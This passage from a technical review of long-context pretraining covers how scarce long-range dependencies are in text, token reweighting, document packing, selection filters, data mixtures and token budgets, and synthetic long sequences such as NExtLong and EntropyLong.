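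Paul, Helm and colleagues (2026), in *OctoLong*, used a simpler version to compare sources of training text. They looked only at the last 8,192 tokens of each text and dropped the second condition:

share of key tokens = (1/8,192) · (number of the last 8,192 tokens with gain > 2)

The short context starts 2,048 tokens before this final block and runs up to the token being predicted, so it grows from about 2,000 tokens at the start of the block to about 10,000 at the end. The probabilities came from two small models, Phi-3 and EXAONE 3.5.

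| Source | Median length in tokens | Share of key tokens | Key tokens in a block of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 88,329 | 0.87% | 71 |
| Academic papers | 16,565 | 1.34% | 110 |
| Code within one repository | 4,879 | 1.82% | 149 |
| News articles | 2,504 | 0.61% | 50 |

On average, only about 71 of the last 8,192 tokens of a book become much easier to predict when the model can look back beyond the nearest 2,000 tokens or more. The median book is over five times as long as the median paper, yet its share of these key tokens is about a third lower. Code may have a higher share because a program often uses a name exactly as another file defined it, whereas a novelist usually reminds the reader who a character is.

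The figure for news is weaker evidence about dependencies, because more than 95% of the news texts are shorter than 10,240 tokens. In a text that short, the short context already reaches the beginning, so the gain is zero by definition. Over half of the repositories are also that short, which makes their higher share more striking.

Dropping the second condition probably inflates all four shares. A token whose probability rises from 0.01% to 0.1% passes the first condition, even though the model still assigns it a very low probability. The ranking also depends on the measure. Paul and colleagues separately calculated how much attention weight the two models gave to distant text when processing the final block. By that measure, books ranked above both repositories and papers. But a model can attend to distant text without predicting anything better, so the key-token ranking is more relevant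 here.

An average can hide large differences between documents. *Which Long Documents Matter?* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) scored 3 million documents of at least 128,000 tokens from Tencent's internal pretraining data, using both of Fang and colleagues' conditions and a larger scoring model, Gemma 4 26B. Only 7.2% of the documents had more than 3% key tokens, and 1.7% had more than 5%. A random sample of long documents therefore contains few that are rich in long-range dependencies. Scoring the whole set to find them takes between 10,000 and 100,000 GPU-hours.

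Jia and colleagues also found that key tokens become more common towards the end of a document. Some of this increase follows from the method, because later tokens have more text far before them that could help predict them. An audit of final blocks, like the one in *OctoLong*, will therefore tend to find a higher share of key tokens than an audit of whole documents.

A more basic problem is that both token-level audits rely on a language model to detect dependencies. A token counts as key only if the scoring model can use the distant text. If current models are poor at this, the audits will undercount the dependencies in the text. Fang and colleagues found that when each model chose its own key tokens, LongPPL no longer separated models that were good with long inputs from those that were not. Shares from studies with different scoring models and different short contexts are therefore not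 directly comparable.

### The effect on the training loss

As in the recipe file, the equal weighting of tokens leaves a few distant dependencies with little influence on the loss. If distant text lowers the loss on each of the 71 key tokens in the book's final block by 3 units, the average over the block falls by

71 × 3 / 8,192 ≈ 0.026

The loss weights every token equally, so a model could lower it just as much by predicting every token in the block 0.026 units better from nearby words alone. *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* (Helm, Daheim and Gurevych, 2025) suggests that this equal weighting contributes to models' trouble with long contexts.

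Fang and colleagues tested a similar idea by changing the weights while keeping the text the same. Their loss multiplies each token's term by

wᵢ = min( p(xᵢ | lᵢ) / p(xᵢ | sᵢ), 5 )

A token that distant text doesn't help predict has a weight of about 1. A key token, with a ratio above 7.4, gets the maximum weight of 5. If the other tokens in the book's final block had a weight of 1, the 71 key tokens would make up about 4% of the total weight instead of 0.87%. The model being trained calculates the weights, so this method needs no separate scoring model.

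They trained Llama 2 7B on books in 32,000-token sequences for 200 steps, once with each loss. The new weights raised accuracy on the number-lookup task from 24% to 46% and the RULER score from 42.7 to 49.7, but the score on LongBench, which has more realistic tasks, rose only from 26.9 to 28.2. The RULER gain shrank to 0.7 points with a different method of extending the context window, and lookup accuracy rose by only 2 points when scientific papers replaced the books. Calculating the weights made training take about 80% longer, but the reweighted model was usually ahead after the same number of hours.

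This comparison is better evidence about the cause than any count, because the two models were trained on the same text for the same number of steps. Equal weighting seems to hold back long-context learning, at least in short training runs on small models. The gains were largest on looking things up, the skill most like predicting a key token.

Counting only large gains may make the training signal look weaker than it is. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) measures how predictions change each time the context doubles, up to 64,000 tokens. In almost all settings, more than 40% of tokens became easier to predict, and they always outnumbered those that became harder. Most of these improvements must be too small for the tokens to count as key tokens. The small improvements still reward the model for reading distant text, but perhaps mainly for picking up its subject and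 style. A model can do that without finding a particular fact.

### Packing unrelated documents together

Packing joins short documents end to end to avoid wasting computing power on padding. When the documents are unrelated, this makes training sequences longer without adding long-range dependencies.

Suppose a sequence of 32,768 tokens holds eight articles of 4,096 tokens each. No prediction in it can depend on anything more than 4,096 tokens back. In ordinary training, each token can still attend to everything before it, and about seven eighths of the pairs of a token and an earlier token span two articles. If the first seven articles are about birds and the last is about tax law, the first seven don't help predict the last. The model gets the lowest loss by ignoring the earlier articles, so training rewards it for disregarding distant text.

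In *LADM*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a preliminary experiment on this before developing a method for selecting documents. They trained four copies of Llama 2 7B, each on 0.5 billion tokens in sequences of 32,000 tokens. Three copies received sequences made of shorter pieces, and the fourth received text from documents longer than 32,000 tokens. They then gave all four a needle test at eight input lengths and several needle depths.

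| Training sequences | Average needle score | Score at 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Eight pieces of 4,000 tokens | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Four pieces of 8,000 tokens | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Two pieces of 16,000 tokens | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Whole documents | 0.88 | 1.00 |

All four models were trained on sequences of the same length, so length alone can't explain the differences. The model trained on the shortest pieces found the needle every time in a 4,000-token input but only 22% of the time at 20,000 tokens. We would expect this drop if training had taught the model to attend only within the current piece.

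The individual scores are noisy, though. The model trained on whole documents scored 0.60 at 16,000 tokens and 1.00 at 32,000, which is hard to explain except by chance. The long documents probably also differed from the short ones in subject and style. Since a needle test requires only copying, the experiment doesn't test whether packing harms harder tasks, such as re-ranking.

Chen, Wu and colleagues also trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on 32,000-token sequences and measured its attention on 1,000 samples built in these different ways. The model attended more to distant passages in whole documents than in the packed samples, so its attention reflected the lack of connection between packed pieces.

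A larger comparison by Jia and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained Qwen2.5 3B on 6 billion tokens, using either randomly chosen long documents or documents packed into 128,000-token sequences. The two models scored about the same at a test length of 8,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, the model trained on long documents scored about 2.5 points higher on HELMET and 3.3 points higher on RULER. These gains are modest, and packing may do better in other conditions. Microsoft's developers of MAI-Thinking-1 found that repacking their existing training mixture into 256,000-token sequences was sufficient.

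One remedy is to block attention between documents in the same sequence. *KORMo* (2025) reports that this raised a Korean model's average test score from 43.38% to 44.48%. Blocking attention stops the model from using one document to predict an unrelated one, but it also splits a long sequence of short documents back into short sequences, which give the model no practice at long range.

Another remedy is to pack related documents together. *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026), a paper on medical records, cites a study by Shi and colleagues in which this worked better than random packing. This may be because related text raises the share of key tokens. Paul and colleagues measured 2.24% key tokens in one collection that extends documents with retrieved related text, more than in the books, papers or single repositories.

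### Whether a small share is enough

A small share of key tokens can still be a large number. The smaller Olmo 3 model's continued pretraining used 50 billion tokens, of which 34%, or 17 billion, came from the long-document pool. If 1.34% of those were key, as in the academic papers that Paul and colleagues measured, the model was trained on about 228 million key tokens. This estimate is rough because they measured different papers, and only the final blocks of each, but it makes it harder to argue that models are never trained on long-range dependencies.

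Longer training does seem to help. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, trained 109 combinations of model size, short-text training and long-text training. They found that LongPPL followed the formula

log(LongPPL) = A/N^α + B_s/D_s^β_s + B_l/D_l^β_l + C

where N is the number of parameters, D_s is the number of tokens in short sequences and D_l is the number in long ones. The other letters are constants fitted to the results. LongPPL falls as any of the three quantities grows, so even more training on short sequences makes a model better at predicting key tokens. Some of what looks like skill with distant text is apparently general skill at prediction.

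Qiao and colleagues then continued training a 1.22-billion-parameter model on about 100 billion tokens in 32,000-token sequences. Its RULER score was still improving when this training ended, and the benefit remained after they extended the context to 128,000 tokens and applied SFT. Scarce dependencies may therefore slow learning without preventing it. But the experiment didn't vary how common key tokens were, so it doesn't show how much faster a model would learn from denser text.

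A theoretical argument also suggests that next-token prediction can teach long-range structure. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) studies recurrent neural networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time. It proves that, for any number k, optimizing next-token prediction yields a model whose text is hard to tell from real text in the following sense: no algorithm of limited size can distinguish k tokens of the model's text from k tokens of the real document after the same opening. The required model size grows with k but not with the length of the document.

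The loss function is therefore not an obstacle in principle. But the proof assumes successful optimization, and a real training run stops earlier. In the book example, ignoring the distant text raises a model's average loss by only about 0.026 units, so a run could end with a low loss even though the model hasn't learned much of the skill of using distant text.

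## Choosing long documents and the mixture for continued pretraining

If long-range dependencies are scarce in ordinary text, a developer can look for long documents that have more of them and choose what other text to mix in. Researchers have tested both choices, usually by extending the context window of the same small model with different data each time.

### The Chen filter

Chen and colleagues built their filter on perplexity, the standard measure of how well a model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average loss:

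PPL = exp(loss)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. Lower is better.

The filter cuts the first 32,768 tokens of a document into 256 segments of 128 tokens. It then takes an earlier segment j and a later segment i, and calculates three scores. Dependency strength is the proportion by which seeing segment j lowers the perplexity of segment i:

strength = (PPL(i) − PPL(i | j)) / PPL(i)

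Dependency distance is the gap between the two segments as a share of the largest possible gap:

distance = (i − j) / 255

Dependency specificity guards against repetition. In a file that prints the same table over and over, any segment makes any later one easy to predict, so strength is high throughout. The filter therefore checks how the improvement for segment i is spread over all the segments before it. It converts the improvements into shares p that add up to 1 and calculates their entropy, E = −Σ p log p, which is highest when the shares are equal:

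specificity = (E_max − E) / E_max, where E_max = log(i − 1)

Specificity is 0 if every earlier segment helps equally and close to 1 if only one of them helps. The score for the pair is

(strength + distance) × specificity

and the document's score is the sum over all pairs whose strength passes a threshold.

Suppose segment 230 of a contract has a perplexity of 40 on its own and 30 when it follows segment 26, which defines one of its terms. Strength is 10/40 = 0.25 and distance is 204/255 = 0.8. With a specificity of 0.5, the pair scores (0.25 + 0.8) × 0.5 = 0.525. If the definition were only ten segments back, the pair would score about 0.145. Once a pair passes the threshold, distance can affect its score much more than strength does.

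Each document has 32,640 pairs, so Chen and colleagues sampled 5,000 pairs per document and measured perplexity with a small model of 350 million parameters. To check the scores, they picked 100 documents with strong long-range dependencies and 100 with weak ones. Of the 100 documents that scored highest, 89 had strong dependencies.

They then extended the context windows of Llama 2 7B and 13B to 32,768 tokens by training on long books and code, plus a fixed sample of ordinary text. They compared the whole collection with a random half and with the top-scoring half of each source. Training on either half took 3,000 steps, or about 12.6 billion tokens, and training on everything took twice as many. On the list of 300 key-value pairs, the 7B model scored 86.0 with the top-scoring half, 52.6 with the random half and 59.5 with everything. The 13B model hardly benefited, scoring 84.1, 82.2 and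 84.1 respectively. On eight more realistic LongBench tasks, the top-scoring half beat the random half by an average of about 1.2 points for both models and was slightly ahead of the full collection. The filter was therefore useful mostly because it halved the training.

All three scores seem necessary. On questions about 20 documents, removing any one of them lowered the 7B model's accuracy from 45.2 to between 42.7 and 43.5, just below the 43.8 for random selection.

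One weakness of the filter is that it compares two segments without the text between them. If a witness's name appears 20,000 tokens back and again in the previous paragraph, the filter still gives credit for the distant mention, even though a model reading the whole document wouldn't need it.

### Selection by attention

Two later methods use attention instead of perplexity. When a model processes a token, each layer assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, and the weights add up to 1. A large weight on a distant token suggests that the model is using that token.

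Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LongAttn*, pass a window of 32,768 tokens through the first layer of Llama 3.1. For each token, they add up the weights on everything at least 8,192 tokens back, and they average these sums over the window to get its dependency strength. They also prefer windows in which the distant weights vary little, so that a few tokens with huge weights can't dominate:

score = z(strength) + 0.5 · z(−variance)

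Here z rescales each quantity to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

Using only the first layer takes about 1/32 of the computing time. It also avoids the large weights that deeper layers put on a document's opening tokens regardless of their meaning. But the first layer processes each token before the model has combined it with its context, so its weights may reflect recurring words more than connected ideas. The average strength was 0.43 for papers, 0.40 for books and 0.39 for code. A model that spread its attention evenly would score 0.40 on any text, so a typical strength is not by itself evidence of a dependency.

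LADM, the method that Chen, Wu and colleagues developed after their packing experiment, measures attention between spans of 128 tokens. For this they used the 1.1-billion-parameter model from their study of packing, which they had trained on 5 billion tokens of random long text. If a(i, j) is the total weight that span j places on an earlier span i, then

span score(j) = σⱼ · Σᵢ a(i, j) · (j − i)

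document score = Σⱼ (j / 256) · span score(j)

where σⱼ is the standard deviation of the weights for span j. The factor (j − i) rewards distance. To save time and exclude local connections, the method skips the opening span and the four nearest ones, and samples every fourth span from the rest. The model has the whole preceding text in its context, so a name in the previous paragraph competes for weight with the mention 20,000 tokens back.

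The methods use different criteria for a good document. LADM and the Chen filter favour passages that depend on a few particular earlier ones, whereas LongAttn favours evenly spread attention. When Chen, Wu and colleagues scored the same collection with LADM and the Chen filter, the Chen filter ranked old books last and gave much higher scores to chat logs from a software support channel. LADM ranked books, papers and legal documents high and the chat logs low. The scores alone can't show which method is right, so the training results matter more.

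### How much selection helps

| Method | Models trained | Training tokens | Average LongBench gain over random long data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen filter | Llama 2 7B and 13B | About 12.6 billion | 1.2 points |
| LongAttn, 8B scoring model | Llama 3 | 5 billion | 3.0 points |
| LongAttn, 70B scoring model | Llama 3 | 5 billion | 2.3 points |
| LADM | Four models of 3B to 13B | 1 billion | 2.4 points |

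Each study used a different set of LongBench tasks, so the rows aren't directly comparable. Two of the studies also tested the Chen filter, which beat random selection by 2.5 points in Wu and colleagues' experiment but by only 0.2 points, averaged over four models, in the LADM experiment.

LongAttn's largest gains were in retrieval. On RULER's harder needle tasks, 5 billion tokens chosen with the 70B scoring model scored 85.2, compared with 78.2 for 5 billion random tokens and 81.8 for 20 billion. But the 20 billion random tokens did better on RULER as a whole (73.0 against 69.9) and on LongBench (28.2 against 26.8). Selection hurt one kind of task, finding the most common words in a long list. With 10 billion tokens, random data scored 53.3, LongAttn with the 70B scorer 31.9 and the Chen filter 19.4. Perhaps documents in which one passage refers to another give little practice in adding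 things up across a whole text.

All four models did better with 1 billion tokens selected by LADM than with 2 billion selected at random. However, the scoring model also needs training, which reduces the saving. Measured as parameters times tokens, that training takes about 80% as much compute as training a 7B model on another billion tokens. When Chen, Wu and colleagues trained the scoring model on 1 billion tokens instead of 5 billion, Llama 2 7B's LongBench score dropped from 37.8 to 36.2, slightly below the 36.5 it reached with 2 billion random tokens.

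LADM's biggest gain on LongBench, 4 points for Mistral 7B, may come partly from the model keeping more of its general ability, not just from better handling of long inputs. Training on random long documents cut the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 59.6 to 38.2, while training on LADM's selection cut it to 52.8.

Ettinger and colleagues compared two filters while developing Olmo 3. The first, which needed very little compute, used gzip, an ordinary file compressor, and dropped the 20% of text that compressed best and the 20% that compressed worst. This should catch repetitive tables and garbled scans. The second needed more compute and dropped documents with the fewest key tokens, or with key tokens bunched together. No variant of the second filter beat gzip, so the team used gzip. The filters removed only the worst fifth of the documents, or the extremes at both ends,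 so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from keeping just the richest few. It does suggest that removing junk gives much of the benefit when the collection is already good.

### Which long documents to use

Gao and colleagues tested the mixture more thoroughly than the selection studies did. In each experiment, they trained Llama 3 8B on 5 billion tokens in 64K-token sequences, applied SFT, and averaged the model's scores on the six kinds of HELMET task at 32K and 64K tokens. They built the long part of the mixture from 64K-token pieces, each taken from a single document, and the short part by packing documents together.

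They first varied the long part, keeping it at 60% of the tokens:

| Long documents | Key-value lookup | Learning from labelled examples | Re-ranking | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web crawl | 84.1 | 67.5 | 28.1 | 50.9 |
| Scientific papers | 90.3 | 68.0 | 28.0 | 51.4 |
| Code repositories | 99.2 | 61.2 | 29.0 | 52.3 |
| Books, repositories and papers, equal parts | 98.3 | 66.9 | 29.4 | 53.3 |
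| Books | 94.9 | 72.2 | 30.7 | 53.8 |
| Books and repositories, equal parts | 96.0 | 73.9 | 29.4 | 54.6 |

Code was best for looking things up but worst for learning from examples. The researchers left the files in each repository unsorted because sorting them by dependency would have moved related files closer together.

The ranking doesn't match the key-token audit, in which books had a lower share of key tokens than papers or code. Here books were the best single source and papers did little better than the web crawl. The density of strong dependencies evidently isn't the only thing that makes a document useful. Books may offer more varied connections, or many weak ones that the audit didn't count. (The gap between books alone and the best mixture is under a point, which could be noise.)

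### Why all-long training fails

Gao and colleagues next varied the proportion of long documents. The average score was highest with 60% long and 40% short documents, and training only on long documents clearly hurt it. As the share of long documents rose, learning from labelled examples kept improving, but performance on short tasks fell steadily.

Perplexity on the last 32K tokens of 64K-token books kept improving as the share of long data rose to 100%, so a developer who relied on it would have chosen one of the worst mixtures tested. Perplexity was misleading partly because key tokens have little effect on the average loss. The test may also have favoured the long mixtures because half of their long text was books, and training on books makes a model better at predicting them.

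Perplexity also predicted LongBench scores poorly in the LADM experiment. At 32,768 tokens, Llama 2 7B had a perplexity of 2.375 with random data, 2.387 with the Chen filter and 2.372 with LADM. Random data and LADM differed by about 0.001 in average loss, but their LongBench scores were 34.7 and 37.8. The model trained with the Chen filter had the worst perplexity but scored 35.5, higher than with random data.

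### The effect of the short documents

Changing only the short 40% also changed the results:

| Short documents | Long-task average | Short-task average | GSM8K (school maths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before long training | – | 66.0 | 44.7 |
| DCLM-Baseline (filtered web pages) | 52.0 | 64.8 | 39.4 |
| SlimPajama | 52.9 | 64.2 | 41.9 |
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | 53.0 | 63.0 | 39.4 |
| Mixture of seven sources | 54.6 | 65.5 | 46.6 |

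The best mixture was half web pages, with 10% each of Wikipedia, instruction examples, Stack Exchange questions and answers, scientific papers and mathematical web pages. Training on educational web pages alone gave the worst results on short tasks, even on the knowledge test it should have helped with.

The choice of short documents moved the long-task average by 2.6 points, compared with 3.7 for the choice of long documents. Fewer than 1% of the documents in the winning short-document mixture are longer than 32K tokens, so these documents can hardly have taught the model to use text that far back. Part of a long-task score must therefore reflect general skill, and a change to the long documents can raise the score without improving the model's use of distant text.

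How much short data to use depends on which abilities the developer wants to preserve. In Olmo 3's 10-billion-token trials, 66% long data lowered a set of short-task scores by 2.5 points, while 34% lowered them by only 0.8. The final mixture used 34%. The long data included documents as short as 8,000 tokens, so only about a quarter of the mixture came from documents longer than 32,000.

### Training length and token budget

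Gao and colleagues trained their final model on 20 billion tokens at 64K and another 20 billion at 512K. Scores on short tasks dropped at the start of each stage and then recovered, so anyone who stopped early would have overestimated the damage.

The second stage also helped with inputs short enough for the first. The researchers trained the 64K model on 4 billion more tokens, using sequences of either 64K or 512K, and tested both versions at 64K. The version trained on 512K sequences scored 32.9 on re-ranking, compared with 28.0 for the other, and 98.5 on key-value lookup, compared with 95.0. Its advantage on the other two tasks was half a point or less.

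Their explanation is that longer documents contain more opportunities for long dependencies. In a 64K document, only the last 4K tokens have at least 60K tokens before them. Eight such documents provide 32K of these positions, whereas one 512K document provides 452K, about 14 times as many for the same number of tokens. This counts positions where a long dependency could occur, whether or not one does. The explanation also holds only if learning to look back 10K tokens doesn't fully teach a model to look back 60K.

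Developers must also adjust the position encoding for longer sequences. Most of these models use RoPE, which rotates each token's internal vectors by an angle that depends on the token's position, and developers usually slow the rotation by raising a constant called the base. In Gao and colleagues' 64K experiments, raising the base from the original 500,000 to 8 million increased the long-task average from 29.1 to 54.6, a far larger difference than any choice of data made.

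The finished model used 40 billion tokens for long-context training, while Llama 3.1 8B used 800 billion. The finished model still averaged higher on HELMET at 128K, with 49.4 compared with 46.5 for Llama. On RULER, however, it scored 71.9 and Llama scored 81.3. Gao and colleagues consider RULER too narrow and noisy to be reliable, but a developer who cares mainly about retrieval might reasonably prefer Llama.

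### Recipes from 2025 and 2026

Later developers have mostly used more tokens, and they differ widely in how they raise the length.

| Model | Tokens for long training | Sequence lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Gao recipe (2024) | 40 billion | 64K, then 512K |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | 50 or 100 billion | 64K |
| Olmo Hybrid (2026) | 100 billion | 64K |
| Mellum 2 (2026) | About 117 billion | 128K |
| Instella-MoE (2026) | About 120 billion | 64K in both stages |
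| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | Part of a run of 32–33 trillion | 4K, 16K, 64K, then 1M |

Ettinger and colleagues list 400 billion tokens of long-context training for Kimi K2 and 840 billion for DeepSeek V3.1, but fewer than 20 billion for Nemotron Nano 2. Developers also schedule this training differently. It came after midtraining for Qwen 3, before midtraining for Llama 3.1, and only after SFT for GLM 4.5.

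*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes gradually raising the sequence length during the main pretraining run and emphasizing scientific papers and technical reports among the long documents. The smaller V4 model scored 44.7 on LongBench-V2, a harder successor to LongBench, compared with 40.2 for the much larger V3.2. The architecture, data and training all changed between the two models, so the gain can't be credited to the choice of documents.

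Teams agree more about packing. DeepSeek-V4, Olmo 3 and Instella-MoE all block attention between documents in the same sequence, as the Gao recipe did. In the Gao experiments, blocking raised the long-task average from 53.6 to 54.6 and the short-task average from 64.9 to 65.5. The DeepSeek and Olmo teams also pack documents so that as few as possible are cut, which substantially improved Olmo 3's long-context scores.

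It is less clear which mixture works best. Ettinger and colleagues found that academic PDFs did better on RULER than other long-document recipes and that longer training kept improving scores, especially at long lengths. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model from JetBrains, contradicts both findings. Its developers added Olmo 3's long-document mixture to their own data, with everything else fixed, and RULER scores fell by 2 to 3 points at every length. Several other mixtures gave nearly identical scores. After about 30 billion tokens, every RULER score was within roughly a point of its final value at 117 billion.

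The disagreement may come from differences in the starting data. The Mellum team's data already included long records of AI agents at work and sets of related code files, so Olmo 3's PDFs may have added little. Both teams also relied on RULER during development. Scores on its synthetic tasks may level off while harder skills such as re-ranking are still improving.

*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) shows that a model's long-context score can rise substantially without new data. The model, from the Allen Institute for AI, combines attention with another kind of layer, and its long-context training used 100 billion tokens of Olmo 3's mixture. With the position adjustment used for Olmo 3, it scored 76.9 on RULER at 64K. When the developers removed RoPE for the long-context stage, it scored 85.0. None of the selection methods in the experiments above raised overall RULER scores by that much.

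### Repairing lost short-context skill

Even a mixture with mostly short data can damage a model. Olmo 3's long stage lowered the 7B model's average mathematics score from 59.8 to 54.4 and the 32B model's from 69.7 to 61.4, while MMLU changed by less than a point. These drops undid part of a large gain in mathematics from midtraining.

One possible repair is to merge checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Merging averages each of their weights:

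θ_merged = (θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃) / 3

If copies of a model have drifted in slightly different directions, averaging them can cancel some of the drift without further training. Ettinger and colleagues tried this before the long stage by running midtraining twice for the 32B model. The two versions scored 66.8 and 65.4 on mathematics, and the averaged model scored 69.7. Early trials with the 7B model showed no similar gain.

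For the long stage, they averaged the last three checkpoints of the 32B run. The 61.4 on mathematics is the score after that merge, so merging didn't prevent the loss. All three checkpoints came from the end of the same run and had probably lost much the same skill, so averaging them could remove noise but restore little of that skill.

Additional training is a more direct way to recover lost skills. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a first stage of training on Olmo 3's 100-billion-token mixture, followed by a second on about 20 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and reasoning. The second stage kept the sequence length at 64K tokens so that the model could recover those skills without going back to short inputs.

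The starting model matters too. When Gao and colleagues started from the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B instead of the base version, GSM8K after long training rose from 46.6 to 57.7 and the long-task average rose slightly, from 54.6 to 55.0. After SFT, their final model averaged 69.4 on short tasks, compared with 69.5 for the same starting model given the same SFT but no long training. By that measure, training on 40 billion tokens barely reduced short-task performance.

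### A budget for 40 billion tokens

The final Gao recipe used 30% code repositories, 30% books, 3% textbooks and 37% short documents. In tokens, this comes to:

| Component | Stage 1 | Stage 2, 512K documents | Stage 2, shorter documents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code repositories | 6.0 billion | 3.0 billion | 3.0 billion | 12.0 billion |
| Books | 6.0 billion | 1.0 billion | 5.0 billion | 12.0 billion |
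| Textbooks | 0.6 billion | 0.6 billion | – | 1.2 billion |
| Short documents | 7.4 billion | – | 7.4 billion | 14.8 billion |
| Total | 20.0 billion | 4.6 billion | 15.4 billion | 40.0 billion |

Even in the 512K stage, only 23% of the tokens, or roughly 9,000 sequences, come from material of the full length. The researchers based these proportions partly on supply, because very long books are rarer than very long repositories.

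Stage 1 took 2,200 H100 GPU-hours and stage 2 took 12,200, although both covered 20 billion tokens. The computation needed for attention grows with the square of the document length, and 512K-token sequences have to be split across several GPUs. A developer who needs only 64K could train on all 40 billion tokens at that length in about 4,400 GPU-hours, but would give up the gains in re-ranking and lookup.

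This budget leaves room for selection, because keeping the better half of SlimPajama's long books would leave 16.6 billion tokens for a run that needs 12 billion. Wu and colleagues scored a collection of about 36 billion tokens in 50 GPU-hours with the 8B version of LongAttn, well under 1% of the compute for the full run. But all three filters scored pieces of at most 32,768 tokens, so a high score is not evidence that a book's opening chapters help predict its last ones.

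## Building synthetic text with long-range dependencies

Filtering can only select existing documents, and few of them contain many long-range dependencies. Several teams have therefore built long training texts. Some add exercises to long documents or join short ones together. Others collect code from many repositories or rework records of AI agents' work.

### Exercises added to long documents

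The simplest method is to take an ordinary long document and add an exercise that requires looking back at earlier text. The *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team used this method for models with a context window of 1 million tokens. The team had plenty of long web pages, papers, books and code, but judged the links between distant passages in them too weak.

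The team added three kinds of exercise. In fill-in-the-middle, the model has to write a missing passage using the text on both sides. In retrieval exercises, it has to give the paragraphs that match certain keywords, or the paragraph before or after a given position. In paragraph reordering, it has to put a document's shuffled paragraphs back in their original order.

Suppose a 60,000-token report on a port ends with an instruction to copy the paragraph that comes after the one on dredging. That paragraph is 150 tokens long and 50,000 tokens back. A model could only guess at the names and figures without it, but can predict nearly every token with it, so one instruction creates up to 150 long-range dependencies, compared with about five in the recipe file. However, needle tests already measure copying, and many models do it well. Reordering paragraphs is harder because the model also has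 to work out which one comes next.

Yang and colleagues trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens, then 32,768, and then doubled the length three times to 262,144. In each of the last three stages, 75% of the sequences had that stage's maximum length. The 14-billion-parameter model's RULER score at 128K was 37.6 after the 32,768-token stage and rose to 56.0, 83.8 and 87.6 after the three doublings. Its score at 4K fell from 96.8 to 95.6.

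The report credits the exercises with significantly improving the use of distant text. However, it doesn't compare runs with and without them, and each stage also used longer sequences. RULER is also a favourable test, since many of its tasks closely resemble the retrieval exercises.

### Pushing the parts of a document apart

Most documents are short, so a method that builds long sequences from them has far more text to work with. Random packing does this but creates no dependencies between the documents. *NExtLong* (Gao, Wu et al., 2025) instead moves the parts of a single document farther apart.

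They cut the document into chunks of up to 2,048 tokens. For each chunk, they searched a large collection for the most similar chunks from other documents and inserted these after it as distractors. An 8,192-token document gives four chunks. With 15 distractors after each, the sequence has 4 × 16 × 2,048 = 131,072 tokens, and chunks that used to be adjacent are now 30,720 tokens apart. A term defined in one chunk and used in the next now creates a long-range dependency.

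The distractors need to be similar to the document. If a text about glaciers continued after 30,000 tokens about cooking and football, the model could find the earlier part by its subject alone. When the distractors are also about glaciers, the model has to work out which passage belongs to the same argument. In the experiments, the most similar distractors worked best. Repeating the document's own chunks as filler hurt performance, presumably because the model could copy from a nearby repeat.

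Gao, Wu and colleagues compared five ways of building 128K-token sequences from the same two collections of short documents. For each method, they trained Llama 3 8B on about 4 billion tokens and averaged its scores on RULER and five kinds of HELMET task at lengths from 8K to 128K.

| Contents of each sequence | Average | Synthetic recall | Re-ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random documents | 52.9 | 62.3 | 19.2 |
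| A document and its most similar documents (KNN) | 51.0 | 64.2 | 18.8 |
| A chain of similar documents (ICLM) | 50.4 | 64.0 | 14.0 |
| Documents that answer related queries (Quest) | 55.3 | 69.1 | 22.4 |
| One document with similar text between its parts (NExtLong) | 62.6 | 82.6 | 31.5 |

Two of the three methods that join related documents did worse than random packing. One of them, ICLM, had beaten random packing in Shi and colleagues' own study of their method. A shared subject evidently doesn't guarantee useful dependencies. If two articles about tides are joined, for example, a model can identify the subject from the first few lines of the second without using the first.

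These scores come from models without SFT, and ranking models before SFT can be misleading. Gao, Wu and colleagues also trained a version with a 512K window, gave it SFT on UltraChat and compared it with the model from the Gao recipe on LongBench v2. Their model scored 30.4 and the other 27.2, but the questions have four options, so guessing would score 25. On the 108 questions with the longest inputs, their model got 29 right (26.9%) and the other got 17 (15.7%), while guessing would get about 27. Their model did better, but this is hardly evidence that it could use very long inputs.

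### Keeping text only if it reduces uncertainty

Inserting distractors lengthens any dependencies a document has but does not ensure that it has any. In *EntropyLong*, Jia, Chen and colleagues (2025) added a check for them. They found places where a model was unsure of the next token, searched other documents for text that might help predict it, and kept that text only if it made the model less unsure.

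They measured uncertainty by H, the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token. The formula is the one that the Chen filter applies to its shares, but with the result in bits. An entropy of 6 bits means that the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among 64 equally likely tokens. The method has four steps:

1. Calculate the entropy at every position in a document, and mark those where H is more than two standard deviations above the document's mean.
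2. Take the 16 words on either side of each marked position and use them to retrieve the 32 most similar passages from a collection of over 1 billion documents.
3. Put each passage in front of the document and calculate the entropy at the marked position again. Keep the passage with the largest relative reduction, provided that it exceeds 0.4.
4. Shuffle the passages kept for all the marked positions and put them in front of the document to make a 128K sequence.

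In one example, a summary of a philosophy paper mentions Otto Neurath's "criticism of Descartes' views on science". The model's prediction of the next word is uncertain right before "criticism". The search finds a passage about Neurath's rejection of universal truths and his doubts about Cartesian rationality.

Suppose the document's mean entropy is 2.0 bits, with a standard deviation of 1.4. The threshold is then 2.0 + 2 × 1.4 = 4.8 bits. If the entropy before "criticism" is 6.0 bits, the method marks that position. With the Neurath passage in front, the entropy falls to 1.92 bits, about the same as choosing among four equally likely tokens:

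reduction = (6.0 − 1.92) / 6.0 = 0.68

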